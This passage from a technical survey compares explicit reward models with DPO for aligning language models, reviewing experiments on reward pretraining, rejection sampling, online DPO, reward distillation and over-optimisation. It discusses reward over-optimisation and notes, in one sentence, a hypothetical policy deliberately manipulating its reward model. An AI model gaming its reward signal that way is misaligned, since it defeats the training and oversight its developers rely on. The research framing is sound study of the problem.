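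POLAR's lead over the others has several causes, which an ablation on one of the policies separates. Training with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to the 150,000 human rankings, raised this policy's score from 56.5 to 59.7. Letting the reward model see reference responses raised the score to 60.8, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2. The pretraining thus added 2.4 points, or 3.2 in the same test with the smaller POLAR. The references alone would not have been enough, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them left the policy at 56.4.

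Dou and colleagues also present POLAR as a way to use fewer labels, and one table in their paper lists about 40 million labelled samples for the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. But elsewhere they put that model's training set at 80,000 pairs, which is fewer than POLAR used.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found less benefit from better reward models. It enlarged the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters and trained it on a wider mixture of preference data, but the resulting policies gained only up to about 5 points in mathematics and very little in other categories. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the reward model's size made almost no difference even to best-of-n selection. That task may be too easy to judge for a larger model to help. WorldPM's results also suggest this, since size mattered for questions of fact but much less for subjective comparisons.

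### Accuracy is a rough guide

Dou and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it, so a developer can't rely on a leaderboard to choose one. Their two POLAR models were about equally good at predicting human preferences, but the larger one produced policies that scored 1.7 points higher. The versions without pretraining also did well on the preference tests but fell behind in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues cite three earlier studies that reached the same conclusion.

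The three-response example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how this can happen. A reward model that scores them 0, 1.9 and 2 ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But it barely distinguishes B from C, and the best policy for those scores gives B 50% of the time and C 37%, compared with 53% for C under the true rewards. The policy depends on the distances between the scores as well as their order, and accuracy measures only the order. A benchmark's fixed responses may also differ a lot from those the policy produces halfway through training.

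Large differences in reward model accuracy do seem to predict which policies will be better. On one set of human preferences, InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was 66.7% accurate, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model 72.4% and the smaller POLAR 74.0%, and the policies trained with them ranked in the same order. But this is a sample of only three very different models, and POLAR had the advantage of references. Developers could reasonably use benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, then choose among the rest by tuning a small policy with each.

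### Giving the outside pairs to DPO

A supporter of DPO could reply that if 15 million forum comparisons contain useful information, the developer can add them to DPO's training set and still do without a reward model. The gains above would then be an argument for more data, which both methods can use.

The reply is right about the information in the data, but the policy may have trouble using it. Forum users wrote the answers in these pairs, in a style that a chat assistant almost never produces. DPO can learn which of two such answers is better and still do little to improve the answers the assistant does write, or change them in unintended ways. The standard precaution is to fine-tune the model on the winning responses first, but here that would teach it to write like a forum user. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't generate text. It can learn from forum answers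 what people find helpful and then score responses in the assistant's own style.

That reasoning is plausible, but the closest measurement gives it little support. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO's lead over DPO on Stack Exchange data was half its lead on UltraFeedback, where language models had written the responses. If reward models were much better than policies at learning from forum answers, the gap should have been wider on Stack Exchange. However, the experiment used a small dataset and didn't adapt either model to its real task with a second one, so it is weak evidence about pretraining on millions of pairs.

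Swamy and colleagues considered the more general idea that explicit reward models do better because they can learn from a wider range of data than policies can. They pointed out that the best public reward models were trained on much more varied comparisons than most DPO policies. But a further round of training with the reward model improved the DPO policy even when all the training summaries came from the starting policy, so a reward model doesn't need varied data to be useful. They saw no sign that policies and reward models differ in how well they learn from varied data.

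They allow for exceptions such as the maze, where almost any comparison between a path that reaches the exit and one that doesn't can help train a reward model. The same haphazard collection of comparisons may miss many of the junctions that a policy has to learn. Outside data would then help the reward model much more than the policy. It is hard to tell in advance whether a given language task is more like the maze or the summaries.

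Their test also removed variety from both routes, whereas the reply in defense of DPO is about adding it. A direct test of that reply would compare four policies: one tuned with DPO and one with a reward model, both using only the developer's own pairs, and two more tuned the same ways with the same outside pairs added. If the outside pairs helped the reward-model route more, that route would have an advantage that DPO couldn't match by collecting the same data. The experiments here each cover only part of this design. WorldPM and POLAR show that a reward model benefits from outside training, but they don't include a DPO policy trained on the same data.

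### When the sources disagree

Outside comparisons can also do harm, because people who label different datasets want different things. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) trained 1.8-billion-parameter reward models on three kinds of conversation, almost all in Chinese, separately and together. The table shows their accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Role-play | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
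| The same category only | 56.7% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| All three categories | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Adding the other two categories gave each reward model two to five times as much data but made it less accurate. All the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so these small models, trained on few examples, performed poorly even without the extra data. Still, the result suggests that more comparisons don't always help, for explicit reward models as well as for DPO.

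Quan probably reached the opposite result from Wang and colleagues partly because of model size. The smallest WorldPM model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also failed to learn anything general about correct answers from 15 million pairs. The order of training may also matter. Quan mixed all the categories, so the model was trained on conflicting labels at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained on the forum data first and the target comparisons afterwards, so the later training could override what the model had learned from the forum data where the two disagreed. Quan's remedy uses a similar sequence, starting from a general reward model and then training a specialist for each category.

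A developer could copy that sequence with DPO by tuning on the outside pairs first and the target pairs second. But the 15 million forum pairs would then change the model that has to talk to users, and a few thousand target pairs might not undo every bad habit it picked up. If the same training spoils a reward model's ability to write, it doesn't matter, because a reward model only scores text. The developer would also have to repeat the long first stage for each new base model, while one pretrained reward model can be used to train many policies.

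### When adding the pairs isn't enough

The reply in defence of DPO also assumes that the policy could learn as much from the outside pairs as the reward model did. The WorldPM results cast doubt on this for small policies. Trained on the same 15 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model learned to recognise correct answers in subjects where the 7-billion-parameter model got worse. A developer could train a 7-billion-parameter policy on all those pairs and still miss most of what the larger model learned from them. By scoring the small policy's responses, a 72-billion-parameter reward model can teach the policy some of what it could not have learned from the pairs directly.

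This advantage comes from a reward model that scores responses more accurately, and it doesn't require a reinforcement learning loop. The advantage is also easy to overestimate. In the comparison by Dou and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM improved policies by only about 1 point more than Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model.

A developer may have access to a reward model but not to the comparisons it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained the reward models in their reinforcement learning test on in-house comparisons. A company with such data could publish its reward model but keep the comparisons private, because they contain its users' conversations or cost too much to give away. An outside developer could then run PPO against the published model but couldn't use the company's comparisons for DPO.

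## Using an explicit reward inside DPO

A developer who has a published reward model but not the comparisons it was trained on can still fine-tune with DPO, by using the reward model's scores to label the better response in each pair. Some methods also train the policy on the difference between the two scores, which an ordinary preference label doesn't include. If these methods work as well as PPO, a developer can get the full benefit of a reward model without reinforcement learning.

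### Choosing and labelling the pairs

A developer who uses a reward model to label pairs still has to decide which responses to compare. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best pairs would come from the optimal policy, because DPO is meant to estimate that policy. Developers can't sample from it before training, but they can use a reward model to approximate such samples.

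Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates that it hasn't yet kept. In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. RSO keeps A 14% of the times it comes up, B 37% of the time, and C always. Since the reference policy writes A far more often than C, the first response that RSO keeps is A with probability 0.18, B with 0.29 and C with 0.53. These are the optimal policy's probabilities.

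A smaller $\beta$ means trusting the reward model more. As $\beta$ approaches zero, RSO keeps only the highest-scoring response, as best-of-n selection does, and with a very large $\beta$ it keeps every response.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested RSO on forum summaries and assistant dialogues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and used it to choose and label responses for a 770-million-parameter policy. The starting policy generated 64 candidates per prompt, and RSO kept 8. RSO consistently beat DPO trained directly on the human pairs, in both automatic and human evaluations. But the reward model was about 14 times as large as the policy, so some of the improvement may have come from its size making it more accurate.

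RSO uses the sizes of the scores to choose which responses to keep, but the final training step uses only which response in each pair won. All the candidates come from the starting policy, whereas PPO and GRPO keep scoring new responses as the policy changes.

### Labelling fresh responses

Online DPO, called iterative DPO when it runs in separate rounds, draws new pairs from the current policy. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PPO on forum summaries, using the same reward model for both. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to a human-written one. REBEL is the paper's own method, which also uses the size of the reward difference.

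| Method | 1.4-billion-parameter policy | 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO on human pairs | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Online DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Online DPO closed half the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO for the smaller policy and about two-thirds of it for the larger one. A developer can therefore get much of PPO's benefit from winner-and-loser labels on fresh responses. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment also suggests this.

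For the larger policy, the reward model scored ordinary DPO's summaries slightly higher than PPO's (2.40 versus 2.37 on average), although GPT-4 preferred PPO's far more often. The DPO policy's KL divergence from the starting policy was also more than twice the PPO policy's.

### Explicit and implicit labels

A developer without a separate reward model can label the new pairs with the implicit reward of a policy already trained with DPO. Lin and colleagues compared this with labels from an explicit reward model on Gemma 2B. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, then used each to label responses to a different set of prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

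| Labels for the new pairs | Starting model | After ordinary DPO | After one further round | After two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Two further rounds with explicit labels improved on ordinary DPO by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point with implicit labels. The second round added very little in either case. The larger gain from explicit labels fits the evidence that implicit rewards are less accurate on unfamiliar responses, but it comes from one small model on one benchmark.

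In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much larger gains without an explicit reward model. Their method, DICE, starts with a DPO-tuned policy and samples several responses to each prompt. It scores the responses with the implicit reward, pairs the best with the worst, and runs DPO again with the current policy as the new reference.

Two corrections stop the policy from simply reinforcing its own mistakes. The first is a penalty for length. Without it, the response that the implicit reward ranked highest was on average 1,031 characters longer than the one it ranked lowest. DICE therefore uses

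$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response, and chooses $\alpha$ so that winners and losers are about equally long on average. In one dataset, an $\alpha$ of 0.023 reduced the average difference to −21 characters. The second correction mixes some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round, so that errors in the implicit reward don't gradually replace what the policy learned from them.

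On AlpacaEval 2, DICE raised the length-adjusted win rate by 8.0 points for a model based on Mistral 7B and by 9.4 points for one based on Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues found both corrections critical. They also report that DICE was competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the result on Gemma 2B. Model size may partly explain this, since Lin and colleagues found a smaller accuracy gap between the two rewards at 7 billion parameters than at 2 billion.

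DICE suggests that self-labelling works, at least for models of this size, which Rafailov and colleagues had left as an open question. Self-labelling doesn't replace a pretrained reward model, because the implicit reward contains no information from comparisons that the policy never trained on.

### Matching the size of a difference

Labels from a reward model still omit how much better the winner is. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep this information by training the difference between two implicit rewards to equal the difference between the explicit ones. Distillation is the general name for training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Their loss is

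$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - [\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big].$$

As in DPO, the partition function cancels because the loss uses only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. The pairs need no human labels, and the developer can calculate all the explicit rewards before training.

Suppose the winner's explicit reward is 0.1 higher than the loser's in one pair and 3 higher in another. DPO uses the same label for both. The table shows how strongly one training step increases the difference in implicit rewards, for several current values of that difference. A negative number means the step decreases it. The two losses use different scales, so the numbers can only be compared within a method.

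| Current implicit difference | DPO, either pair | Distillation, explicit difference 0.1 | Distillation, explicit difference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −5.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

Distillation initially pushes 30 times as hard on the second pair and stops when each pair reaches its target difference. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's ends up only 1.1 times its value under the reference policy for the first pair, and 20 times for the second. DPO pushes equally hard on both pairs and never stops completely.

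DPO could also learn the difference from repeated human labels, because people would choose the first winner about 52% of the time and the second about 95%. Preference datasets rarely contain enough judgements of the same pair for this. Relabelling with a reward model doesn't help if the higher-scoring response is always labelled the winner, because every repeated label for a pair would be the same.

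Fisch and colleagues show what can go wrong when DPO has no stopping point, using a very simple language model that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose people prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". Only "good" distinguishes the preferred sentence, so DPO keeps raising the probability of that word. As training continues, the preferred sentence becomes less likely and "good good good good" becomes the most likely output. A real language model takes context into account, so it need not fail this way, but the example shows how DPO can increase the margin between two sentences while making the preferred one less likely. A finite target for the margin stops the increase before it reaches that extreme.

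### Whether this replaces reinforcement learning

In theory, distillation can gain as much from a reward as reinforcement learning can. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the RLHF objective, if the pairs cover every possible response and the reference policy gives each response a nonzero probability. The proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the reward model can be any size, even much larger than the policy.

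No dataset covers every possible response. If the pairs contain only A and B, distillation leaves C as undetermined as DPO does. Adding pairs with C takes only the computation to generate and score them, but the developer has to include such responses in advance. PPO and GRPO score whatever the policy writes during training, which is their main advantage over distillation on a fixed set of pairs.

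PPO also trains a value function that helps assign credit to individual tokens. Distillation, like GRPO in its usual form, uses one score for the whole response.

Using an explicit reward helped most clearly when the preference data were biased. Fisch and colleagues treated one reward model as the source of true preferences and selected 30,000 pairs of summaries, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. For each mixture, they trained another reward model on the selected pairs and distilled it into a policy. Distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer. It also did better when the longer summary won in more than 60%.

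Training five reward models on subsets with different proportions of long winning summaries gave further gains on the datasets that favoured short summaries. The policy matched whichever reward model was closest to its own implicit reward, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This lets a developer hedge against a bias in the data, but only after identifying it, because the five subsets were chosen by length.

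Distilling a single reward model into the policy gave no measurable advantage over DPO on ordinary comparisons of helpful responses. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the distilled policy and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of comparisons, and the rest were ties. With several reward models, the distilled policy won 49.7% and the DPO policy 46.9%. The reward models were trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, so these results don't show whether a reward model trained on other data would help.

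### Reward-aware losses and REBEL

Nvidia used a related method, reward-aware preference optimization, to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe the general version. It first converts the explicit reward difference into a probability,

$$p^* = \sigma\big(\eta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the rewards. If $m$ is the difference in implicit rewards, the loss, apart from a constant, is

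$$-\,p^* \log \sigma(m) - (1 - p^*)\log \sigma(-m).$$

DPO is the special case $p^* = 1$, which treats every winner as infinitely better than the loser. With $\eta = 1$, reward differences of 0.1 and 3 give $p^*$ values of 0.525 and 0.953, so the initial pushes on the two pairs are 0.025 and 0.453. The push can never exceed 1, so an extreme score from the reward model has less influence than under the squared distillation loss.

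REBEL uses the squared loss, but replaces the fixed reference policy with the current policy and draws fresh responses for each update. Each update then approximates one step of KL-penalised reinforcement learning without a value function. REBEL had the highest win rates in the summarisation table. With 6.9-billion-parameter policies, its win rate was 78.1%, compared with 68.4% for DPO and 77.6% for PPO, as reported by other researchers. The lead over PPO was too small to matter.

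These methods overlap with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues show that a squared reward-aware loss on several fresh responses per prompt is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. A developer who starts with DPO, adds the size of the rewards to the loss and then samples from the current policy can therefore end up running RLOO.

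### How much the size of the reward adds

Gao, Chang and colleagues isolated the benefit of using the reward's size by training models with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same responses. They generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used a public reward model, ArmoRM, to select the best and worst.

| Measure | Starting model | DPO | REBEL, one round | REBEL, two rounds | REBEL, three rounds |
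|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 22.9% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 22.6% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 48.5% | 48.1% |
| Arena Hard | 22.3 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 30.0 |

REBEL gained 25.4 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval in its first round, and DPO gained 22.0. Knowing only which response the reward model preferred was therefore enough for about 87% of the improvement. On the other two measures, also using the size of the reward added half a point or less. Later rounds raised the AlpacaEval scores but lowered the Arena Hard score, and Gao, Chang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

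This is also direct evidence that DPO can use a pretrained reward model. Meta had already tuned the policy before releasing it, and training on ArmoRM's labels still nearly doubled its win rate without PPO.

Sun and colleagues made a broader comparison, treating Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They started from versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, generated responses to 120,000 real user prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one. The table shows how often the judge preferred the tuned policy's response to the starting policy's on new prompts from the same source. For the last two rows, they replaced the judge during training with a reward model fitted to the pairs the judge had labelled.

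| Training method | Reward used | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | Judge's labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Reward-aware, fixed pairs | Judge's scores | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward-aware, four fixed responses | Judge's scores | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Reward-aware, four fresh responses | Judge's scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO, four fresh responses | Judge's scores | 77.9% | 78.5% |
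| Reward-aware, four fresh responses | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO, four fresh responses | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With fixed pairs, using the size of the reward gave no advantage over DPO. On a separate set of prompts, the reward-aware method was about 1 point ahead with the smaller model and 1 point behind with the larger. DPO can probably recover much of the missing information from patterns across 120,000 pairs. Fresh responses helped much more, raising the reward-aware method's win rate by more than 8 points with both models.

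RLOO did worse than DPO at 70 billion parameters even though it had access to the true judge throughout training. Its training also became unstable in one reported run. Performance therefore depends on the update rule as well as on access to a reward and fresh responses.

The last two rows are the strongest result in favour of DPO when both methods use the same labels. DPO finished 13 points ahead of the learned reward model at the smaller size and 29 points ahead at the larger. The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. Swamy and colleagues found the opposite on summaries, where their reward model ranked only one batch of responses per round. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model in the ordinary way and didn't look for a better one, so their result shows that a weak reward model can remove the benefit of fresh responses, but it provides little evidence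 about a strong one.

A developer can also repeat offline training in rounds, with new responses and new labels each time. When Sun and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model in rounds, both the offline and online versions improved, and the gap between them narrowed. After three online rounds, the model's win rate on the separate prompts was 93.8%, up from 85.5% after one. The true judge was also available during these rounds.

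### Several candidates at once

A reward model can compare more than two responses, and DPO-style training can use all the scores. In the method that Zhang and colleagues call DDO-RM, each prompt has a set of $K$ candidates. The policy's current scores give each candidate a probability $p_i$ within the set, and the rewards $r_i$ determine a new target,

$$q_i \propto p_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, r_i}{\tau}\right),$$

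where $\eta$ controls the size of the change and $\tau$ is the temperature used to turn scores into probabilities. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between $q$ and the policy's probabilities, so the policy moves towards the target for all the candidates together.

If the current probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\eta/\tau = 1$, the target probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Almost all of C's gain comes from A, and B barely changes. A single DPO pair of C and A would not specify a target for B.

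The method depends more than DPO does on accurately scaled rewards. If the reward model overstated C's reward, C's target would rise, while DPO's label would stay the same. The update also redistributes probability only among the candidates. If none of them is good, their scores can't lead the policy to a better response, whereas PPO and GRPO might sample one later.

Zhang and colleagues reported a small advantage over DPO on a 410-million-parameter model, but this doesn't test their main idea because each prompt had only two candidates. They name PPO with the same reward model as the fairest comparison, and GRPO when there are many candidates, but ran neither. Experiments by Sun and colleagues give some reason to doubt the idea, since their reward-aware method did not improve significantly at either model size when it used four fixed responses instead of two.

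### What developers did

Developers have combined reward models and DPO in several ways. According to Fisch and colleagues, Meta used offline DPO for Llama 3, and the developers of the open model OLMo used it too. Sun and colleagues describe Meta's recipe as repeated rounds of offline training, each with newly collected preference data. This lets DPO train on newer responses without continuous reinforcement learning, if the developer can afford the labels.

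Nvidia changed its recipe within a few months. For Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct in 2024, it used the reward-aware loss with two fixed responses per prompt. This training was offline, like DPO's, but used scores from an explicit reward model. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, Nvidia used a reward model with RLOO, so the policy trained on its own newly generated responses. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Sun and colleagues give this as an example of training where a strong reward model or a program can check the answers.

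Based on their experiments, Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training for developers with a strong reward model or a reliable automatic check, and repeated offline training on new comparisons for those who instead have plenty of human labelling capacity. In both cases they favour the reward-aware loss, which their own company introduced, although plain DPO matched or beat it on fixed pairs in three of their four comparisons.

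## What an explicit reward model costs and how it fails

When Sun and colleagues tuned policies against a learned reward model, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A reward model also takes memory and computation, and training a policy against it can be slow even when it is accurate. DPO avoids some of these drawbacks, but it can over-optimise too.

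### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they have to assess the policy again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n selection or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

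They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. If the starting policy's gold score is zero, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial rise, and a larger $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient here) means a stronger downward pull later. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

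The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of samples. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
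| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 responses gives about the same quality as picking the best of four, but takes 15,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

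The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

One of their examples is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the sponge's. A policy can therefore get a high gold score and still give answers that people would reject.

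### Why quality falls and what delays it

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality. A response that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, but choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

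Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimised further against them before gold scores fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy did, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

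A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as ending training early would, but it didn't produce a better policy at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their PPO settings. They also expect their curves to stop holding if a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their policies could not do.

Another remedy is to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model for each of $k$ rounds, while covering the same total distance $d$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula predicts a final gold score higher by $\beta d \log k$. Four rounds would add about $1.39\beta d$. But the developer must pay for new comparisons in every round, which reduces one of the main savings of a reward model.

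### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer with more comparisons can optimise further before quality falls, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

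$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Raising $K$ helps only up to roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, the policy moves further from its starting point but cannot gain more.

If $pM$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the limit on the gain rises by only about 40%. In this setting, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, although real reward models can generalise. The predicted pattern still held in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

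Aouad and colleagues let the policy use the comparisons in any way, with or without a reward model, so in their setting the limit would also apply to DPO.

### The same rise and fall under DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of forum posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

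With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately and performed much worse than the others. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on HH-RLHF.

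The RL curve that Gao and colleagues had found for gold scores fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the RL curve. Correcting for response length changed where the decline began but didn't prevent it.

Training statistics don't show when the decline begins. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. A developer using RLHF has a similar problem, because the proxy score can keep rising after quality has peaked. In both cases, the developer needs a separate judge of the policy's responses.

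### Why unseen responses gain probability

When annotators compare only A and B, the DPO loss leaves the probability of C undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues also explain why training tends to move probability away from the responses in the dataset. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

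$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that the winning responses lose on average must go to other responses.

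Some of this movement is necessary. In the three-response example, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimal ones were 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average log-ratio under the reference policy is −0.33 even though the new policy is optimal, because response C had to go from least likely to most likely. But the loss can fall just as far when the probability moves to a bad response that nobody compared.

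Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, and repeated DPO runs spread it differently.

The experiments on the two routes used different tasks, models and measures of quality, so they don't show which route over-optimises more.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

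Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor basis for reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses spread around their average.

In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the push that reinforcement learning gives to response $y$ is

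$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose one reward model gives A, B and C scores of −1, 0 and 1, while another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and reserves very low scores for gibberish that the policy almost never writes. Both rank the responses perfectly. With the usual reference probabilities, the initial push towards C is 0.26 with the first model and 0.0026 with the second.

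Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

The second model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 22 times longer, all else being equal. The policy can't speed up quickly either, because the quantities that control how fast the push can grow are also small.

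To test the theory, they tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO and treated the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained several proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

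| Reward used | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, all from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
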